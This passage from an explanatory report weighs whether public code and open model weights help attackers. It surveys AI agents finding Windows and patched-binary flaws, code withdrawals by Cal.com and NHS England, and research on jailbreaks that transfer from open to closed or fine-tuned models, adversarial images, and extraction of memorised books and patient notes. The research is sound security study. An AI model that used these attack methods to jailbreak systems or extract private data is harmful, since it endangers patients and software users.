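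Puzzle programs are small, but agents have also found flaws in commercial software whose source is secret. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes Slyp, an agent that was given Windows components in binary form. (COTS means "commercial off-the-shelf".) Slyp found all 64 vulnerable functions in a test on 20 components. Two ordinary coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, found 61 and 49 without special tools, while the best conventional analysis program found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

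Proving that a flaw was real was harder. In 67.5% of cases, Slyp produced a crash that a debugger could confirm. The ordinary agents produced none until the researchers gave them Slyp's tools, which made them competitive. Outside the test, Slyp has found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, 23 of which have received CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly recorded flaws. Microsoft has paid $203,000 in rewards for the work.

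These results show that agents can find flaws in one of the world's most heavily examined programs without its source code. They don't measure how much the source would have helped, because nobody outside Microsoft could run the same agent with it. With the source, Slyp might have found the same flaws faster, or found others.

### What a security update gives away

Even if a company keeps its source code private, releasing a fix can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions. This used to take an expert days or weeks. Meanwhile, many users have not installed the update. Almost two months after Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, was announced, 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable.

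Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make this comparison in *CYBERBINGYM*. They took 100 past flaws from 53 open-source projects and compiled the versions of each program from before and after the fix. The agents received both binaries but no source code or description of the flaw. An agent "recovered" a flaw if it produced an input that made the old version fail but not the new one. It "exploited" the program if it could also use a flaw to read a secret file from a running copy of the old version.

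| Agent | Flaws recovered | Programs exploited | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 |

The two results differ so much because a crash shows only that something went wrong in the program. To exploit it, an attacker has to control what the program does next. Many failed runs stopped at the crash or kept pursuing an idea that could not work.

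On 20 of the tasks, the researchers also ran Codex with only the old binary. Adding the fixed version raised its recovery rate from 55% to 90% and the number of programs it exploited from two to five. In some runs, Codex judged that the flaw fixed by the update was of little use to an attacker and looked for a better one. Written descriptions of the flaws did not help Codex on a different set of 50 tasks, where its exploitation rate was 24% without them and 20% with them.

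Results from single attempts understate what a persistent attacker could do. When Codex had three attempts at each of 20 tasks, its exploitation rate rose from about 12% to 25%. Ordinary defences lower the success rate. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with standard compiler protections. Codex then exploited only two of them, though part of that fall came from chance and technical failures rather than the protections.

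The tests used old memory errors in isolated copies of the programs, and the model providers had switched off their models' safeguards, so the results don't show how often such attacks would succeed on live systems. They suggest that even if the hospital distributes its booking program only as a binary, attackers can use each security update to find the flaw in the version that slower clinics are still running. Installing the update promptly protects those clinics more than hiding the source does.

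### Flaws that wait for a fix

The equivalence theorem assumes that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far fixes can lag behind discovery when AI finds the flaws. Since April 2026, the company and its partners have used its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic privately reports some of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and records them in a public ledger.

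VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed as of 2 November 2026, only 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers.

The figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been fixed. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date (Anthropic, 2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, out of 5,087 reported. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article in the German technology press, the 217 are those among the 629 that also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that the dashboard showed 421 fixes. By the dashboard's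 count, maintainers released about 208 fixes in two months, not 15.

Even so, reports have arrived faster than fixes. In May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, according to a copy of its text at Openwall (2026). The number of reported flaws without a fix therefore grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500 in under six months.

That backlog overstates the number of real, neglected flaws. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. VulnCheck writes that they rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. Many reports are also only weeks old. A ratio of fixes to reports doesn't measure how quickly flaws are repaired. For that, researchers would need the time from report to fix for each flaw.

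Much of the delay comes from checking possible flaws, which starts before a maintainer sees them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws in October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Flaws reported with solid evidence seem to get fixed more often. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and verifies each flaw before reporting it, and 80% of its 120 findings now have a fix. But KIberblick has an interest in presenting its method well, and 15 projects are far easier to follow up than 680.

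Delay matters because reports don't stay private indefinitely. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details, and may add 14 days if they are making progress. Overloaded projects may also stop keeping reports private. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, which attackers can read as soon as the maintainers can.

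Attackers use only a small share of the flaws available to them. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, or 0.45%. For all recorded flaws the share is about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures that Clubic, a technology news site, reported in November 2026. Both figures cover only detected attacks, and the flaws Anthropic found are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them. Still, 1.4% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November is about 1,300 flaws.

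When repairs are slow, faster searching helps attackers more than defenders, which upsets the symmetry in Anderson's argument. It is unknown whether closed software does better. The ledger covers only open-source projects and, as KIberblick points out, omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

### When thieves take the source

Theft gives an attacker the source while outside testers still lack it, which is the worst case in Anderson's calculation. A well-documented example is the theft from F5, a US company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect network traffic for large organisations. In October 2025 F5 announced that attackers working for a foreign state had spent a long time inside its systems and downloaded part of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about flaws that F5 had found but not yet made public.

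F5 said in the announcement that it knew of no attacks using those undisclosed flaws and had found no sign that the intruders had altered its software. It released security updates at the same time. Its statement covers only the period up to October 2025, so it doesn't establish whether the thieves used the code afterwards. Linking a later attack to the theft would be difficult, because a flaw works the same way whether the attacker found it in stolen source, in the binary or by comparing two updates, and the Windows results show that agents can find flaws without the source.

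The stolen notes on unfixed flaws were probably more immediately useful to the thieves than the source code, which they would still have to search for flaws. F5 could make the notes much less valuable by fixing the flaws and persuading customers to update. It had no comparable remedy for the source code, which will remain valuable as long as BIG-IP contains undiscovered flaws.

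## Whether to withdraw code that is already public

In spring 2026, two organisations that had published their code for years decided that AI had made publishing it too dangerous. They were a seller of software much like the hospital's booking program and the body that runs England's health service. Their critics replied that hiding code doesn't fix it, and that attackers could already have copies.

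### Cal.com and NHS England

Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling appointments, closed its production code in April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet wrote that finding flaws used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, whereas an AI can now search public code systematically. Pumfleet compared open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Pumfleet also wrote that AI security products each find different flaws, so a company can't tell when its code is safe.

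Cal.com left a version of its code public under the name Cal.diy. By then, the code behind its own service had diverged from the public version, and the company had rewritten the parts that handle logins and data. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* reports that Cal.diy lacks features that businesses need, such as team accounts, and that its documentation sends commercial users to the paid product. The article questions whether AI was the reason for the change or a convenient excuse, and the missing features are consistent with either explanation.

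NHS England's decision covered far more code. On 29 April 2026 it sent staff a note that made every repository (a project's code and the record of its past changes) private by default, according to Terence Eden's *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026). Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's digital unit, helped write the policies that the note reversed. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (Digital Health News, 2026) reports that teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption, and that the other public repositories were to become private on 11 May. In the note, which Eden reproduced, NHS England warns that public repositories can reveal design decisions and configuration details to AI models such as Mythos. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), an analysis for the Open Source Security Foundation, reports that NHS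 England made the decision after receiving warnings about flaws through Project Glasswing.

NHS England called the restriction temporary. *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Eden, 2026) reports that it had closed nearly 200 repositories by mid-May, though Kimmich and John cite other counts, as high as 850 or more. The closures continued into the autumn. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026) counted at least 152 repositories that had disappeared from the public pages of four NHS-related organisations since the start of September. About a third of these organisations' repositories had gone since May, including code for vaccination services and for producing health statistics. On 23 November, Näder found no sign that NHS England had reversed its policy. Näder writes for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code,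 and the count may include repositories that teams moved or deleted for other reasons.

### The argument for withdrawal

Neither organisation set out a complete argument, but their statements suggest one with four premises:

1. AI has made it cheap to search public code for flaws.
2. Attackers depend on that code to find the flaws they use.
3. Withdrawing the code denies it to them.
4. The loss of outside scrutiny costs less than the exposure that withdrawal avoids.

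There is good evidence that searching code for weaknesses has become cheap. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations spent £13,000 on AI models to scan public government code and recorded 407 findings, at about £32 each. That figure excludes the pay of the staff who checked the results, and the organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses. By December the total had risen to more than 1,300 across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). In the same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

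Defenders also benefit when AI makes flaws easier to find. The nine organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The Coordination Centre adds that public code was easier to scan, because departments had already reviewed it for publication and could share it with AI companies with little further checking. So AI makes it more dangerous to leave a flaw unfixed, but this alone doesn't show that attackers gain more from public code than its owners do.

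How much attackers need the source code depends on whether they can get the software's binary. Eden argues that AI tools are just as effective against closed systems, because they can analyse binaries and probe websites. The Android experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this is nearly right for phone apps. But Cal.com's service and many health systems run on servers, so outsiders don't have the binary either. Withdrawing the code is most likely to slow an attacker in those cases.

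Withdrawal does much less for security when the code would not help an attacker. Eden says that most of the health service's repositories hold data sets, guidance, research tools and website designs, none of which could realistically lead to a security incident. If so, closing every repository hides mostly harmless material to protect a small part of the code. Eden also notes that the health service published the code of the Covid contact-tracing app at launch and that no security incident resulted. This is weaker evidence, because experts examined the app closely and a neglected program would not get the same attention.

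Withdrawal also can't retrieve copies. A friend of Eden's archived all of the health service's repositories, and anyone can compare the archive with what is still public to see which ones were withdrawn. An organisation that hides only its most sensitive code could therefore be revealing to attackers which code that is, while closing every repository would reveal less about which ones are sensitive.

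Withdrawing public code generally protects what developers write afterwards better than what they have already published. Old copies become less useful to attackers as the live code changes, so Cal.com has a better case for withdrawal than NHS England. Each rewrite makes the last public version a less accurate guide to what Cal.com runs, although attackers can still read any code the service shares with Cal.diy. If nobody is changing a health service repository, an archived copy stays accurate and making the original private achieves little.

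The harm from losing outside scrutiny is the hardest part to measure. It's FOSS notes that outside researchers found Heartbleed and Log4Shell, another serious flaw in open-source software, because they could inspect the code. But much of the internet relied on the software with those flaws, and a hospital's booking program would attract far fewer reviewers. If nobody outside was reading a repository, closing it loses no scrutiny.

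Research offers limited help. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, which the University of Greenwich carried out for the UK government, screened 14,561 academic records and kept 43. NHS England could test the premise directly by comparing the number of serious flaws that outsiders reported after reading its code with the number of attacks in which someone had used the code. Those attacks would be hard to identify, for the same reason that it is hard to trace an attack to the F5 theft.

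### Closing code for a limited time

The case for a short closure is stronger. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts a period in which AI tools may expose some organisations before they can respond, after which defenders will adopt the tools too. An organisation could hide its code during that period while it finds and fixes flaws. Saif Abed, a health security adviser, told Digital Health News that NHS England's move was "a sensible temporary step". He expected NHS England to publish a threat assessment next, with a funded plan for dealing with the threat.

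Kimmich and John doubt that such a period lasts long. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to five months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. They conclude that a closure justified by what one frontier model can do will be out of date within one release cycle.

But this also gives an owner whose code has unfixed flaws a reason to keep it closed, because more attackers will soon be able to search it. The delay helps only if the owner uses it to fix the flaws. The institute tested Mythos Preview in April, so a gap of five months would have ended around September, when NHS repositories were still disappearing.

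### What a scan of public code finds

Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the security company ControlPlane, used Claude models to scan 349 codebases from 33 UK public-sector organisations. Two-thirds of them had problems, according to *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026). *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026), which apparently describes the same research, reports more than 100 serious flaws, including exposed secrets and gaps in access control. We can't tell from these figures whether publishing code makes it more or less secure without a similar scan of private code for comparison, but they cast doubt on the Coordination Centre's statement that public code has already passed extensive scrutiny.

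The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, left login credentials on GitHub for 18 months. The credentials were for Microsoft Entra ID, a service that controls who can sign in to an organisation's systems. ControlPlane sent one request to check that they still worked, and found that they gave access to all the agency's SharePoint sites, which are used to store and share documents.

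Both sides can use this example, because publishing the code allowed an outsider to find the mistake but also gave anyone else 18 months to find it. Whether withdrawing the code would have helped depends on the kind of problem, as the hospital's booking program shows.

| Problem | Example | Effect of withdrawal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret that should never have been in the code | The password to the appointment database | New readers can't see it, but it still works for anyone who copied it | Cancel the password and issue a new one |
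| A flaw that exists either way | A missing check that lets one patient open another's appointments | Attackers may take longer to find it, but it remains in the live service | Correct the code |
| A detail that only publication reveals | The number of bookings per hour that triggers a fraud check | The number stays secret if nobody has copied it | Keep it in a private file, and change it if it has got out |

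Programs often need a password or key to reach other services, and the easiest way for programmers to supply it is to type it into the code. If they delete it later, it usually remains in the repository's history. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that public GitHub repositories contained more than 500,000 credentials that still worked. Programmers had exposed about 200,000 of them after GitHub began using "push protection" by default to try to stop people from uploading secrets.

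Attackers have automated the search for these secrets. In *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), Microsoft describes attackers who used an AI tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for keys that let an application act inside an organisation's systems. AI agents then used the stolen keys to take further actions in those systems. Even a brief exposure is dangerous when software can both find a key and use it.

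A quick response limits the damage. In July 2025, someone at the UK Ministry of Justice uploaded a file containing a GitHub access token and other credentials. An engineer noticed 33 minutes later, and staff had repaired the leak within 21 hours of the upload, according to the ministry's *Incident on 2025-07-23* (2025). But many organisations never respond. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, reports in *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 64% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

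Making repositories private doesn't stop programmers from leaving secrets in them either. GitGuardian also found that internal repositories were about six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets, according to SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site. Programmers may be less careful when they expect only colleagues to read their code. Someone who breaks into a private repository could therefore find more working passwords than a stranger would in a public one.

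Flaws in the program itself need a different response. Hiding the code can give maintainers time to correct a flaw, as it might for a health service website, but the flaw remains until someone corrects it. The Coordination Centre found an unusual exception in a repository behind an important government service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change and make the repository's automated tools run the outsider's own code. The outsider might then have stolen secrets or altered the project. Making the repository private would have blocked this attack immediately, even by someone with a copy of the code, because the attack depended on being able to comment. Correcting the automation also stops the attack and lets the repository stay public.

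Withdrawing code is most useful for protecting details that an attacker could not otherwise learn, such as the hospital's fraud threshold. These details resemble the hidden alarm sensors in Swire's model. Such details are usually a small part of a program, so a developer can move them to a private file and leave the rest public.

### The Government Digital Service's alternative

On 14 May 2026, about two weeks after the NHS England note, the Government Digital Service (GDS) published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. GDS, which sets digital standards for the UK government, did not name NHS England, but it rejected closing code as a general response to AI. It argued that most of the risk comes from weaknesses in a system and delays in repairing them. Publishing the code creates no weaknesses, though GDS conceded that it can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty"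 and speed up analysis, an effect that AI may increase.

GDS also warned that teams may put off repairs if they feel protected by a closure, and that private versions of the code diverge, which makes it harder to publish again. It added that departments can easily copy a broad justification based on AI, and that each one that does so leaves less code for the others to reuse.

Its alternative is to keep code open by default if each system meets a minimum standard. To meet this standard, the hospital would name someone responsible for the booking program, state how long it will maintain the program, and give outsiders a monitored address for reporting flaws. It would remove secrets and sensitive details from the code and set up controls to keep new secrets out. It would also need evidence that the design is secure, automatic checks for flaws and outdated components, and agreed deadlines for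 fixing serious flaws. If the hospital stopped maintaining the repository, it would mark the repository as archived and either shut down any service still running the code or give that service an owner who could patch it.

A team can still keep code closed if publishing it would create a specific, credible route to harm. It must write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what the attacker would gain from publication, and how the harm could realistically happen. For example, the hospital might argue that people who book appointments in bulk to resell them could read its fraud threshold and stay just below it. That would justify hiding the threshold, but not the code for the calendar or the login page. Exceptions should have an end date, and someone must reapprove them periodically.

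The exception applies only to systems that already meet the minimum standard. GDS does not accept secrecy as a substitute for maintenance, so a team that can't maintain its system safely must find the staff to do so or retire it. This is sound as a long-term rule, but it is little help to a hospital that discovers its booking program is full of flaws and can't hire anyone for three months or switch the program off. Making the code private until then might reduce the risk, particularly if few outsiders have copies. ControlPlane's results suggest that many teams could be in this position, since some public bodies had not met one of the simplest requirements, keeping secrets out of code, six months later.

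### Enforcing the standard

Kimmich and John agree with GDS on the technical questions but doubt that guidance is enough. NHS England already had policies in favour of open code when it closed its repositories. GDS standards apply across government, but enforcement is inconsistent and NHS England has considerable operational independence. Näder's count in November supports their doubt, because the closures continued for six months after GDS published its reply.

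The United States tried a stronger method in 2022, when the White House budget office began barring federal agencies from using software unless its supplier attested to following secure development practices. The office withdrew the requirement in January 2026, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Agencies can still ask for the attestation.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has legally required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Kimmich and John note that most public-sector code falls outside the act, because public bodies don't sell it as a commercial product. The act would therefore do little to make a body like NHS England meet the GDS standard.

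Kimmich and John conclude that enforcement should rely on evidence from the software itself, preferably machine-readable, rather than on signed statements. Parts of the GDS standard can be enforced this way. A program can check every public repository for a named owner, a reporting address, outdated components and recognisable secrets, and could have alerted the Planning Inspectorate long before ControlPlane did. It is harder to check in advance whether a team will repair a serious flaw on time, but timely repair matters more to an organisation's security than whether its code is public.

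## What attackers gain from reading a model's weights

The triage model's weights are billions of numbers that mean little to a person reading them, but an attacker can use them to calculate which inputs will cause the model to make a mistake.

### Calculating weak points instead of guessing

A model turns an input into an output, such as a score for urgency, through a long chain of arithmetic. Software that has the weights can work backwards through the chain and find how much each part of the input raises or lowers the score. Mathematicians call this set of sensitivities the gradient, written ∇f. For a score f, an input x and a small change δ:

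f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

Suppose the triage model also accepts photographs of rashes. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 colour values. An attacker who can only submit photographs and read the score would need about 150,000 attempts to measure the score's sensitivity to each value separately. With the weights, the attacker can compute all the sensitivities at once, in about as much work as running the model a few times. If no colour value may change by more than ε, the score can move by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute sensitivities. Thousands of changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

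Outsiders have better ways to search than testing one value at a time, but the hospital can count, limit and record their attempts. Gradients are less useful for attacking text than images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Zingg and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that open weights probably make attacks on language models more successful or cheaper, although attackers often succeed without them.

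### Systems built on the same model

Few organisations train a language model from scratch. If a hospital, for example, fine-tunes a public Llama model on its own data and keeps the result private, an attacker can still study the public original.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a jailbreak developed on a public model also worked on a private, fine-tuned version of it. They took eight public models with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights, fine-tuned each one for five ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and programming, and treated the results as private.

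Averaged over the eight families, two established methods succeeded 50% and 60% of the time when attackers could read the private version's own weights, compared with 22% and 37% when they could read only the public original. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private therefore gave some protection, but a new method designed for this situation overcame it by using the original and other models fine-tuned from it. The new method succeeded 76% of the time on average, ranging from 62.6% to 89.0% across the families. Three methods that used no weights averaged between 6% and 17%.

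These figures probably exaggerate how much having the weights helps someone attack a public chatbot, because the attackers without the private weights could not query the private model and learn from its answers. The models were also small and had no separate filters on their replies. But further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models safer, lowered the new method's success only moderately, to between 54% and 76%.

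The hospital could try to hide which public model it started from. Attacks built on the wrong public model were usually weaker, but many combinations still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

### Attacks that carry over to closed models

Attackers can also use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one that has no known connection to it. This works well with images. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used open models to alter pictures so slightly that they looked much the same to a person. The aim was to make a closed model describe a different picture, which the attacker had chosen. (MLLMs are language models that also accept images.)

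In August 2026, researchers tested the attack on five commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier method averaged 45.2% on the same models, so closed models can become more exposed as methods improve, even if nobody releases anything new. In a smaller test on six older commercial models, cleaning the pictures first reduced the success rate from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, depending on the cleaning method.

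One likely reason is that many models process images with similar components, often versions of CLIP, an open model that relates pictures to text. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of altered images that mislead AI shopping agents, supports this explanation. It reports 82% success against a standard CLIP component and 39% to 52% against three alternatives, though it describes these tests as preliminary.

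The same study is also relevant to the marginal risk of a release, the risk it adds to what existing models already make possible. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one open stand-in, 41% with two and 45% with four. Once attackers have a few good stand-ins, another similar one helps them little.

Text attacks transfer less reliably. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that its strongest method succeeded 46.67% of the time against GPT-4.1 but only 18.67% against GPT-5, where every earlier method it tested failed every time. The paper attributes the low rates on closed models mainly to separate filters that check a reply after the model has written it. An attacker can't study those filters by reading an open model's weights.

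In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one language model to another if it worked strongly on the first and if the two had similar internal representations of text. They could make a stand-in model more similar to the target by training it on the target's answers to harmless questions. Attackers can therefore get some useful information from a closed model's ordinary replies.

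### Recovering private and copyrighted text

Models memorise some of the text they learn from. Weights make this easier to measure, because they give the exact probability of any reply. The probability of a particular passage of 50 tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gave every token a 90% probability, the whole passage would have a probability of only 0.5%. A high probability for a long passage is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised it.

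Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorised passages from 200 books. They counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it word for word after seeing the preceding 50 tokens. At that threshold, a user would need about 1,000 attempts on average to see the passage once, but someone with the weights can calculate its probability in a single run. The test gave almost no false alarms on books published after the models' training, apart from copyright notices and famous quotations.

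Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues got it to reproduce nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its opening words. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the larger collection that contained these books, so averages can hide such cases. Cooper and colleagues add that a model containing a memorised book might count as a copy under US copyright law, which matters more when a developer distributes the weights than when it keeps them.

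An attacker doesn't always need the weights to extract a book from a model. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used only the companies' services and recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. These were the best results for each model, and most of their experiments with other books recovered no more than 10%.

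Safeguards can hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI and Google could restrict or monitor fine-tuning of their closed models, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy of DeepSeek.

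The hospital has more reason to worry about patients' letters than about novels. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,000 clinical notes from almost 27,000 patients. They tested how much the model revealed to people who knew different things about a patient.

Prompts containing facts such as age, sex and occupation produced almost no memorised text. But when prompts contained the details in a typical appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice), 95.9% of the model's outputs included text copied from that patient's notes. The outputs also revealed sensitive diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.91 for distinguishing which patients had had an abortion and 0.82 for distinguishing which had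 HIV.

About 36% of the copied text was standard wording rather than information about the patient. The training data also included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to show how much harm a leak could do. Even so, the test used only prompts, so a member of the patient's household could do the same with any version of the model that answered freely.

Later fine-tuning may not remove memorised data. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 87% of what models had memorised from medical text survived fine-tuning on new tasks. It also found 3,192 pieces of protected health information in the outputs of models fine-tuned on 10,000 hospital records.

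Reading the weights helps attackers least with membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. If the hospital had trained its model only on letters about HIV patients, learning that someone's letter was included would reveal their diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) reports that attacks without the weights are nearly as effective as attacks with them. *ImpMIA* (2025) found that existing attacks using the weights did worse than the best attacks without them when very few records could be wrongly identified as training data, though it proposes a new method to improve attacks that use the weights.

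A developer that publishes a model's weights may also be giving competitors some of its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes recovering significant amounts of the data that developers had used to teach open models to follow instructions, reason and behave safely. A base model trained on the recovered data regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

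Whether to train a model on private text matters more than whether to publish its weights. However, a hospital that hasn't published the weights can still withdraw the model after a leak.

### Why a published model is hard to repair

When someone finds a flaw in the booking program, a programmer can usually correct a few lines and send out an update. Zingg and colleagues argue that no equally easy and lasting repair exists for a published model. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse a particular request, or try to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but these methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the weakness better. A filter on the model's replies works only if the person running the model leaves it on. Only retraining the model is sure to remove a weakness, and that is too expensive to do after every discovery. Even a model retrained only on harmless text could produce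 something dangerous, because it generates new text.

Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally fails without lasting repairs. Even if defenders found a thousand jailbreaks, that would not make it harder for someone who downloaded the model last year to misuse their copy.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders use the same access. Much of what researchers know about weaknesses in language models came from open models, and developers of closed models have used that knowledge too. Tan and colleagues turned the internal signals that guided their attack into a defence for fine-tuned models that needs little computation. Cooper and colleagues needed exact probabilities to show which books a model had memorised. A privacy auditor could use the same test on the hospital's model before its release.

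Zingg and colleagues accept these benefits but think that attackers currently gain more. They argue that finding a weakness depends mostly on computing power, and that attackers may have more reason to pay for it because they benefit directly from the result.

Their argument is weaker when the person running the model is the victim rather than the one misusing it. A clinic whose triage model misreads altered photographs has good reason to install a filter or a new version, and outside research can help. Defenders also use what they learn from an old model to make the next one safer, even if they can't repair the old one.

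A developer can choose to withdraw or repair a closed model, but repairs aren't always quick. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies in September 2025 that their models could reproduce books. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, though the researchers don't say their findings were the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, their method still worked on some systems.

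### The cost of revealing a defence

A developer that keeps its weights secret still has to decide how much to reveal about its defences. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied the smallest possible disclosure, whether a model has any defence at all. Their attacker uses a stand-in model to alter an image, then submits the image to the real target once. They chose this attack because neither limiting queries nor keeping the target's weights secret prevents it.

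They tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category such as "dog". Of these, 18 served as stand-ins and 163 as targets. A "defended" model was protected against altered images, often by being trained on them. Each model classified pictures from one of two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) or ImageNet (1,000 categories). The table gives the percentage of images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks. In each case, the defended stand-in is of middling strength.

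| Pictures | Target | No attack | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attackers did better on average when the stand-in matched the target, though two of the weakest attacks were exceptions on ImageNet. The strength of the stand-in's defense made no consistent difference. Earlier tests had used only undefended stand-ins and so underestimated the danger to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack on defended targets raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points with an undefended stand-in and by 17.2 with a defended one.

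Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. The attacker chooses a defended or undefended stand-in, and the defender chooses a defended or undefended target. The attacker's payoff is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies, and the defender's is the share it classifies correctly. The two always add up to 100%, so whatever one side gains the other loses. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's payoffs are:

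| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-in undefended** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Stand-in defended** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If both sides choose at the same time, neither should be predictable. A defender who always used a defended model would face a defended stand-in and lose 36.41% of the images. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model, with a probability q that makes both stand-ins equally good for the attacker:

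58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 21.53%, and the attacker's expected payoff falls to 36.07%. The attacker should use an undefended stand-in 5.28% of the time.

If the defender has to reveal its choice first, the attacker matches it. The defender then loses 58.16% with an undefended model or 36.41% with a defended one, so it chooses the defended one. Revealing the choice raises the defender's loss by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.07% to 36.41%.

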